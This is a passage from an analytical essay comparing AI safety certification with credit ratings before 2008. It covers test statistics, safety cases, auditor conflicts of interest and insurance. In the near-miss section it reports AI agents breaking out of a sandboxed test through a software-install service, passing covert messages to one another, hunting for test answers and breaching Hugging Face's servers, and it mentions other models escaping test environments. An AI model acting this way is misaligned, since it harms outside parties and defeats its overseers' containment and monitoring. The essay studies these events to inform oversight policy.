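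Suppose a AAA tranche would fail in any nationwide crash. An agency would need about 3/0.0019, or roughly 1,600, independent decades of data without a crash to show that such crashes are rare enough for Fitch's ten-year default rate of 0.19%. Having thousands of securities doesn't reduce that number, because a national crash hits all of them in the same decade.

The agencies had data from about seven decades after the Depression without a crash. By the exact formula, the probability of a crash could still be as high as 35% per decade. Including the Depression gives one crash in eight decades, which suggests a rate of 12.5%, about 66 times what Fitch's AAA figure allows. The estimate is crude, but including a single old event raises it from zero to a rate too high for any AAA security not built to survive a crash.

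An agency can defend a AAA rating by arguing that a crash is very unlikely or that the tranche has enough protection to survive one. No record could have supported the first argument. The second was much better, and most AAA tranches of subprime deals had small losses because they were so well protected.

### Clean records for AI models

An AI certifier can run trials far faster than one a decade. The UK AI Security Institute paid about $10 for an average hacking run, so 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $300,000. If no failures occurred, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 0.01%.

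Even a low failure rate produces many failures when a model is heavily used. A model that fails in 0.01% of tasks and performs a million of them a day will fail about 100 times a day. To be 95% confident that a model used this much fails less than once a year on average, a certifier would need more than a billion test runs without a failure. Most failures would do little harm, but a certifier concerned with catastrophes has to allow for rare failures that happen where they could do great harm.

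The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the correlation between failures in any two of 1,000 runs is only 0.01, a level that copies of one model can easily exceed. By the effective-number formula used earlier for mortgages, the runs are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%.

Testers also never count the catastrophe itself. They can count how often a model helps with a step toward a biological weapon, but no acceptable test would cause a pandemic. Inferring deaths from test failures always requires a further argument, which the bound doesn't provide. Certifiers have four main substitutes for the missing record: near misses, expert forecasts, causal risk models and written safety cases.

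### Near misses and the Hugging Face breach

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes alone are too rare to learn enough from.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with some of its normal safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI (2026), the environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a service for installing software, then searched for the answers to their test. They took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. This harmed Hugging Face, but the harm was far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe.

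OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the breach a "warning shot" and gives details that a certifier could not have learned from a clean record. Agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another, shared what they had found and divided up the work, so test runs that looked independent were not. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. A certifier who used only solvable tasks might have missed the problem.

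There had been several earlier signs:

- In May, during training, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both late that month.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
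- On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident and fixed some of the weaknesses. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication meant, and testing resumed.

By July 8 the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI did not connect its own models to the breach until July 20, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

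The breach was therefore unprecedented only to people who didn't know about the earlier incidents. OpenAI had a record of one in its systems but didn't consider it when deciding to resume testing. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support the FRONTIER Act, point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that nobody had noticed these break-ins at the time. They argue that the public knows about the events at both companies only because the companies chose to disclose them.

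Such incidents don't seem to be isolated. The day before it admitted its role in the breach, OpenAI described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But a count of near misses is hard to interpret. It can rise because models are more dangerous or because companies are looking harder, and it provides only one of the two numbers in the sum:

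expected disasters per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

Suppose that companies report 20 near misses in a year and none becomes a disaster. The chance of a near miss becoming a disaster could still be as high as 14%, or almost three disasters in a typical year. The true chance is presumably much lower, but the count can't establish that. Investigating each event can help more, by finding out how many further steps would have led to disaster and what prevented them.

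Investigators need to be the ones who choose which period to examine. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included many of the key events, but not the signs in May and June or the decision to carry on after them. To a certifier judging the company, those omitted events matter more than the technical details.

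### Forecasts by experts

Experts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, but their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, estimated long-run risks and spent several months explaining their reasoning and trying to persuade one another. The two groups still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so both groups' estimates may have changed since.

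Later events will hardly settle which estimate was better. If the century ends without extinction, the result will favor the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, because they gave that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Stein made the same point about the housing crash when he said that a single draw can't show whether a probability was right. He was correct, but people whose forecasts have failed can also use this argument to avoid blame.

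Certifiers can at least score experts on shorter-term forecasts, such as what next year's models will be able to do. Some well-informed forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. We don't know whether skill at these forecasts carries over to predicting catastrophes, and experts who read the same papers may be no more independent of one another than Moody's analysts were.

### Causal risk models

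A causal risk model breaks a disaster into steps and estimates each one. For a cyberattack with the help of AI, it might be:

expected disasters per year = serious attempts × chance of success × chance that a success is catastrophic

With 50 attempts a year, a 1% chance that each succeeds and a 5% chance that a success is catastrophic, the expected rate is 0.025 disasters a year, or one every 40 years. These inputs are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. If all three were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the rate could be as low as one disaster in about 1,100 years or as high as two every three years. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the typical range would still run from about 0.004 to 0.17 disasters a year.

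A range this wide can't support an AI equivalent of AAA, but the model shows where evidence would help. Capability tests can narrow the estimate of an attempt's chance of success, while the number of attempts depends on criminals and foreign governments, about whom an AI auditor knows little. Similarly, Stein thought the historical mortgage data were a good guide to how the parts of the problem were related, but not to the overall level of losses.

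Lehman's table suggests how to publish such a model. Its analysts listed each scenario, the losses it would cause and the probability they gave it. A reader who thought a meltdown had a 20% chance could use that probability instead and keep the loss estimates. A single letter grade doesn't allow this, because it combines what the agency understood with what it was guessing. An AI certificate could state what harm the certifier expects if a model's weights are stolen, separately from how likely it thinks a theft is.

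### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each claim broken into smaller claims and linked to evidence. Nuclear and railway companies have long used them. A safety case doesn't need a record of disasters, because the argument is based on how the system works.

A safety case for OpenAI's test environment might have claimed that the models could not reach the internet. That claim would depend on three others: that the service for installing software could do nothing else, that agents could not communicate between runs, and that staff would recognize an escape and stop it. Evidence from May and June contradicted all three. One team noticed a message that one agent had left for another, but it was treated as an oddity. It would have been a reason to halt the tests if OpenAI had written the claims down and given someone the job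 of checking them against incidents.

A written argument can also give false comfort. If a case depends on ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The author can also leave out a claim that nobody thought to question. A safety case for a CDO in 2006 might well have said that national house prices would not fall, and cited as evidence that they had not fallen since the Depression. But because the claim was in writing, a critic could have found it and objected. For an AI model, the critic should be someone other than the developer and should have the authority to reject the case.

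A safety case is probably the best substitute for a missing record of catastrophes, mainly because it can use the other substitutes. Near misses test its claims, a causal model shows which claims matter most, and experts can judge the claims that nobody can test. But a safety case can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely when too little is known about it.

### How bad the worst case can be

The holder of a mortgage security can lose no more than the money lent, which limits the damage from a rating error. If an agency underestimates the chance of default by one percentage point, it underestimates the expected loss by at most one cent per dollar lent.

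The wider crisis had no such limit, partly because other contracts depended on the ratings. When its rating fell in 2008, the bond insurer MBIA became liable for $2.9 billion in termination payments and had to post $4.5 billion in collateral. Similar contract terms helped bring down the insurer AIG. A rating agency could estimate what a tranche would lose, but its model did not cover unemployment or bank failures. Economists could still study the damage done by earlier financial crises.

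Principal caps the loss on a mortgage security, but nothing similar caps the loss from an AI catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act counts more than 50 deaths as catastrophic, and the only upper limit is the number of people alive. This affects how much we can learn from small incidents. Suppose incidents ten times as deadly are always a tenth as likely. Each tenfold range of deaths then adds the same amount to the expected death toll. There are about eight such ranges between 50 deaths and the world's population, so a record that covers only the lowest range would miss about seven-eighths of the expected deaths. Nobody knows whether AI risks follow this pattern. If large incidents are rarer than this, small ones account for a larger share of the expected deaths, but a record of small incidents can't show how quickly the likelihood falls for larger ones.

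Some proposed AI catastrophes also have no precedent of any kind. Pandemics and cyberattacks have happened without AI, so certifiers can study how they spread, but no society has lost control of a system more capable than its own experts.

### Would smaller harms come first?

A common reply is that AI will do small and medium-sized harm before it does anything catastrophic, so society will have a record of such harm in time. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since it alarmed people but was recoverable. OpenAI responded by delaying training runs, isolating its test environments more strictly and spending more on monitoring.

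Smaller harms, however, are informative about larger ones only if they share causes. OpenAI traced the breach to cheating on tests, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and agents taking up one another's goals, all of which could plausibly contribute to something worse. Regional housing busts were also smaller versions of the national one, but unaffected regions could offset their losses. The national bust was so destructive because there were no such regions. An AI failure confined to one company may be similarly misleading about a failure that affects every user of a model at once.

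Someone also has to notice the small harms, recognize what they mean and tell others. Two leading companies failed to do this promptly in 2026, in incidents involving their own systems. People then need enough time to act on the lesson before a large harm occurs. Moody's had about nine months between its sister company's forecast of falling house prices and its own first mass downgrade, and went on rating new CDOs throughout. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every few months, the models involved in the next incident may be much more capable than those involved in the last.

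The reply is weakest for harms that have no small version. A model that was waiting for a chance to escape human control would have a clean record until it tried. An engineered pathogen might infect either nobody or millions. For each catastrophic risk, a certifier should therefore ask what a smaller version would look like and whether anyone could observe it. If there is no good answer, a clean record is not evidence of safety, and approval has to depend on safeguards that would hold in the worst case.

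## Who pays for the certificate and who bears the loss

A certifier that demands safeguards against the worst case will sometimes have to disappoint the company that pays it. Before 2008, the banks that arranged mortgage securities chose the rating agencies and paid their fees, an arrangement called "issuer pays". AI developers will mostly choose and pay their auditors too. Critics of private AI auditing cite this similarity more than any other.

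### Weil's argument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the case against independent verification organizations (IVOs), the licensed private assessors in the FRONTIER Act. The argument in Weil (2026), *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- Developers choose the IVO that assesses them and pay its fee.
- An IVO that wants repeat business gains by being lenient, and a developer can shop around until it finds a lenient one.
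- Customers, reputation and government oversight don't push back hard enough.
- Competition among IVOs will therefore lower standards, as it did among the rating agencies.

The premise about weak resistance matters most, because many trusted certifiers take money from the companies they judge. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical products, and people still trust its mark. Weil argues that buyers want the tests to be strict because they are usually the people a product might injure. An AI model can harm people who have never used it, so its customers have less reason to want strict tests.

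A government could revoke the licenses of lenient IVOs, but Weil argues that this would require officials who know enough to overrule an IVO's technical judgments, and that a government with such officials would have little need for IVOs. That last claim goes too far, because a regulator that repeats one assessment in ten needs far fewer experts than one that carries out all of them.

### What one agency added to its model

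The record of the rating agencies strongly supports Weil's second premise. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs rated by one of the top agencies, comparing the AAA share that the agency's model allowed with the share that the agency approved. The agency often approved more, and the CDOs for which it exceeded the model's share by the most later had the worst downgrades.

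In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009) found that the agency added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share the model allowed, and that 84% of its adjustments were upward. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, it allowed 42.6% and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest share, the agency added almost nothing. The researchers found that experienced managers, insurance and other protections could not justify the additions.

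This pattern is partly automatic, because if all deals end up with similar AAA shares for any reason, such as investors preferring a standard product, the deals with the lowest model results must have the largest additions. The later downgrades are better evidence that the additions were a mistake.

The agency also relaxed its standard for default risk. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. This enlarged the average AAA share by only 2.7 percentage points, less than the additions did. Griffin and Tang calculate that the two together left the average AAA tranche with only enough protection for a BBB rating.

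The way banks and agencies did business made such additions tempting. A CDO's prospectus typically required particular ratings from particular agencies before the sale could go ahead. The bank and the agency could argue over the assumptions, and if they didn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

Even a BBB rating would have been far too high for many of these securities. Moody's expected securities rated one step below BBB to lose 3.35% over ten years, but the senior AAA tranches that Cordell and colleagues studied lost about 55%. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that an agency that had resisted every request and followed its model exactly would still have failed badly. Payment may have influenced the model too, though that is harder to show.

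### Shopping for a rating and matching a competitor

A bank can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose agencies estimate a deal's proper AAA share with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A bank that asks two agencies and uses the higher estimate will get a share about 2.8 points too high on average. With three agencies, the excess is about 4.2 points. A rule that banks must disclose every rating they asked for would largely expose this practice, known as rating shopping.

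Disclosure helps less if the stricter agency raises its rating to match the more lenient one. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012) examined whether agencies did this or banks kept the best rating and dropped the other. Of the AAA money in CDOs with a rating from Moody's or S&P, 84.7% had ratings from both, and the two almost always agreed. If banks had been dropping the lower rating, many AAA tranches would have had only one.

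Moody's and S&P agreed on the grade but disagreed about the risk. Across 724 CDOs for which both agencies' assumptions were available, their estimates of the chance of default on the same deal differed by an average of 30.3%, and their default correlations differed by 57.6%. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically added about 4% AAA beyond what its own model allowed. Each agency was also more likely to make such an addition when the other had made one.

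The agencies' later downgrades of these deals followed their original disagreement. S&P cut its ratings further where it had originally seen more risk than Moody's. This is good evidence that the stricter agency's first assessment contained real information, and that the agency disregarded it to match its competitor.

CDOs rated by both agencies also performed worse than those rated by only one, so investors were wrong to take a second rating as extra assurance. Cordell and colleagues attributed a comparable result to similar models, but Moody's and S&P disagreed over assumptions, so a more likely explanation, at least for those two, is that they matched each other's ratings.

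Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite for single ratings. In their data, the agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches that only one of them had rated, particularly if that agency was S&P, as one would expect if banks had shopped for ratings. However, they studied the securities inside CDOs, and Griffin and colleagues point out that the study's record of downgrades stops in January 2008, before most of the damage. Benmelech and Dlugosz themselves doubt that shopping caused the collapse, because more than 80% of the tranches in their data had two or three ratings.

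The agencies denied bending their standards. In October 2008 S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that S&P had done so to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that the direct evidence was thin, just a few embarrassing emails out of more than two million. But an analyst who knows that the issuer will otherwise go to another agency can usually find a respectable reason to agree to a higher rating without being ordered to.

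Weil is right about CDOs, but competition among certifiers doesn't always have this effect. Griffin and colleagues cite research finding that competition made stock analysts less biased and that a new agency improved the ratings of insurance companies, although other research found that a close competitor reduced the quality of financial audits.

### Corporate bonds and a market without fees

Companies that issue ordinary bonds also choose and pay the rating agencies, yet corporate bond ratings held up much better in the crisis. Benmelech and Dlugosz use them as a benchmark for ratings that reflect economic fundamentals. If issuer payment alone had made the mortgage ratings unreliable, it should have made corporate bond ratings unreliable too.

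Having issuers pay for their ratings did some harm. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* compares S&P's corporate ratings with those of Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones rated lower than S&P did were riskier than the rest, which suggests that S&P inflated some ratings.

Outside scrutiny probably kept the harm small in corporate ratings, because stock analysts study the accounts that companies publish. Research that Griffin and colleagues cite found that when one fewer analyst covered a company, its credit rating rose by about half a step. Few outsiders followed a CDO so closely. The agencies also had hundreds of corporate clients, but only a handful of banks arranged structured deals, so losing one bank's business hurt an agency far more than losing one company's.

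Douglas Lucas, who analyzed CDOs at UBS during the crisis, offers a different kind of counter-evidence. His *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023) looks at S&P's ratings from July 2007 to June 2009. Banks sold $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and almost none after that, so S&P had practically no new subprime fees to win by keeping old ratings high.

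S&P kept high ratings on many subprime mortgage bonds that UBS expected to lose money. In April 2008 UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind the main subprime indexes would lose principal, and S&P still rated a third of those 292 investment grade. In July UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade, and all 257 did lose everything.

Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the ability to judge credit after decades in which the company could make money without it. That is plausible, but S&P may also have been reluctant to downgrade because each downgrade was an admission that it had been wrong, at a time when lawsuits were likely. The Justice Department later sued S&P over its ratings, and S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015. Lucas considers whether banks could have punished S&P by taking other business away, and replies that the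 banks' own analysts were publishing worse forecasts by then. He doesn't rule out the fear of admitting a mistake. He also has ties to both sides of the comparison, having worked for UBS and for S&P's main competitor, Moody's.

The two years show that removing the fees doesn't quickly make ratings accurate, though the fees may still have influenced the original ratings. Likewise, an AI auditor who can't find a model's dangerous abilities won't find them just because someone else is paying.

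### When payment does the most damage

A certifier that weighs only its own income will be lenient if:

value of keeping the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future fees, and a certifier exposed as lenient would lose $40 million in business. Leniency is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. The chance may well be higher than that for a familiar product with a steady flow of results, but it may be close to zero for a new product whose failures take years to appear, especially for an employee who expects to have changed jobs by then.

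This fits the evidence better than payment alone does. Payment explains why most of the adjustments went upward and why an agency matched a competitor whose assumptions it didn't share. It doesn't fully explain why CDO ratings failed so much worse than corporate ones. Novelty and late feedback also contributed, because CDOs of mortgage securities had no long record against which to check a generous rating, and the housing boom postponed the losses.

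AI models are also new, but outsiders can test a public model the day after it is certified, which makes a bad certification more likely to be exposed. That protection is weak for models that only the developer can use, and weaker still for judgments about rare catastrophes, so rules on who pays for certification matter most in those cases.

### Who relies on the certificate

Credit ratings had legal force. In 1933 US regulators began requiring banks to hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, and Lucas traces how the practice spread to insurers, brokers, pension funds and money market funds. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that a fund legally barred from buying risky corporate loans could buy a AAA tranche backed by a pool of them.

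Regulations that relied on ratings gave buyers a reason to like inflated ones. A high rating reduced the capital a bank had to hold and let a fund manager buy securities with a better return. In 1995 the head of ratings at Moody's complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that issuers were now paying for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors. Since 2010, federal regulators have removed ratings from most of their rules.

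Making the people who rely on a certificate bear the losses does not guarantee honest certification. Investors in CDOs bore the losses, yet many preferred not to ask questions.

An AI developer may rely on the certificate more than anyone else does, as evidence that it took reasonable care. Connecticut passed a law this year for a pilot in which certification would help companies in court without fully protecting them. Weil worries that full protection would lead developers to do only what the certificate requires, even when they could cheaply reduce some other risk. His example is California's SB 813, but the objection is weaker there now that the enacted version doesn't offer full protection.

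An AI system can harm people who have never heard of its certificate. Hugging Face had not relied on any assessment of OpenAI's models when those models broke into its servers in July. Investors in mortgage securities could refuse to buy them, and they earned interest for taking the risk. The difference is one of degree, since millions of people who lost their jobs after 2008 had never bought a CDO either. But some of the mortgage losses fell on buyers who could have demanded better ratings, while people who don't deal with an AI company can't put pressure on it by withholding their business.

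### Choosing, paying and disciplining auditors

All three of the current American schemes leave the choice of auditor to the developer:

| | White House accord | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The company | The company, if it wants an IVO | The company, from licensed IVOs |
| Fees | No rule | Cannot depend on the result | Cannot depend on the result of the yearly compliance audit; federal rules on conflicts of interest would cover IVOs |
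| Independence | No definition | State agency will set criteria | IVO must prove independence from the AI industry and report its funding |
| Discipline | None specified | State can withdraw designation | Government must revoke the license on certain grounds |

According to Mascellino, President Trump called the accord morally binding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore have its safety controls judged by the same firm that helped design them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

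The U.S. House of Representatives bill goes much further. It would bar the developer and the compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other. An IVO's lead assessor would have to certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs are independent.

A ban on fees that depend on the result is sensible but limited. If an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for another eight years, $40 million depends on the developer's goodwill, even though each payment is fixed. The bill's sections on IVOs set no minimum contract length and don't require a developer to explain why it switched IVOs. Very few companies are large enough to need an IVO under the bill, so each would be an important client, as the big banks were for the rating agencies.

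The rating agencies have already tried a similar remedy. In 2008 they agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their preliminary reviews whether or not the bank hired them for the final rating. This was supposed to let a strict agency stay in business without winning the deal. But banks have no reason to pay for a review from an agency they know to be strict, and Lucas says they don't buy one. Adding competitors didn't help either. Lucas cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 30,000 ratings in which newer agencies tended to give higher grades than the established ones.

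Because of these failures, it may be better not to let developers choose their own IVOs. A regulator could assign IVOs at random and have developers pay into a common fund. Lucas objects to similar proposals for credit ratings because an agency with a guaranteed income would cut costs instead of doing better work. To counter this, a regulator could plant known flaws in some test models and give more work to the IVOs that find them. That would be easier with AI than with mortgages, because a regulator can't create a bad housing market to test rating agencies.

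Developers disagree about how auditors should be chosen and paid. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's would let developers hire their own auditors.

The FRONTIER Act would discipline IVOs almost entirely through their licenses. If an assessed model contributed to a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so a business ruined by an AI cyberattack could not sue. Those who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence, and even then an IVO that had followed the rules would be protected from liability.

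There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this immunity also covers ordinary carelessness. Under the bill, developers could still hire and fire IVOs, but IVOs would no longer face most of the financial penalty for a careless assessment. Almost the only deterrent left would be the government's willingness to revoke a license, and it might hesitate to do so if there were only two or three IVOs.

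### Insurance as a remedy

Weil would have insurers do the verification. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would pay for the harm they caused, up to the policy limit. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client if it overestimated it. It could hire the same experts as an IVO, monitor the developer during the policy and refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixed a problem. Government would only need to set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay.

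UL's history supports the idea. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed to know which electrical equipment would burn buildings down. American car insurers still fund crash safety ratings for a similar reason.

Insurers have no long record of AI losses to base prices on. Weil replies that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had loss records for them, by charging higher premiums when the risk was more uncertain. Policies would normally last a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights.

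The bond insurers' losses in the 2008 crisis cast some doubt on this proposal. These insurers had promised to cover losses on many of the same CDOs, so they had their own money at stake, and they still misjudged the risk. In November 2007 UBS estimated that one of them, Ambac, would lose $4 billion on its CDO contracts, while Ambac had set aside $284 million. A year later Ambac's write-downs on CDOs of this kind had reached $11.1 billion, about twice the $5.6 billion of equity it had when UBS made its forecast. The insurer AIG wrote down $33.2 billion.

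Weil acknowledges that bearing the risk is not enough by itself, and wants rules on capital and on how much of each loss the developer bears. Those rules would help, but the bond insurers show that a certifier can have every reason to judge a new product correctly and still get it wrong. Insurance removes the certifier's incentive to please the client regardless of the risk, but it doesn't provide the evidence needed to judge the product.

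It also works poorly for the largest losses, as Weil concedes. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so the expected loss that matters to it is:

chance of the event × the smaller of the loss and the insurer's capital

For an insurer with $10 billion, a 5% yearly chance of a $200 million loss costs $10 million a year on average. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe costs it the same, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion. The catastrophe risk costs society $1 billion a year on average, a hundred times as much as the smaller risk, but the insurer has no financial reason to treat it as more serious and would have, in Weil's words, "no more at stake than a paid auditor".

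For these extreme losses, Weil proposes additional measures. Insurers would have to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, and courts could award punitive damages after a near miss. Weil also argues that many measures that prevent ordinary losses, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, help prevent catastrophes. That is probably true of security and containment, but it is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control, since an insurer would have no earlier claims to learn from.

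### The case for licensed verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, believes that government can't keep up with AI and that companies can't be trusted to assess their own systems. Under the IVO model, government would decide what outcomes count as safe, and licensed experts would examine the AI models themselves as well as the company's paperwork. Separating the developer, the tester and the body that sets the standard would make it harder for a developer to choose an easy test.

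Licensed verifiers have a clear advantage over insurers because a regulator can order an IVO to spend most of its effort on catastrophes, even those whose damage nobody could pay for. An insurer would rather focus on the claims it expects to pay. The government could also shut down an IVO with no other business by revoking its license, if it discovered the IVO's mistakes in time.

Fathom thinks verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm, and that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. This comes close to conceding Weil's point about competition where the risks are catastrophic. Insurance could cover ordinary harm, with the insurer choosing and paying the evaluator because it will have to pay the claims. For catastrophic risks, it is safer for the government to assign the IVO and for all large developers to share the cost.
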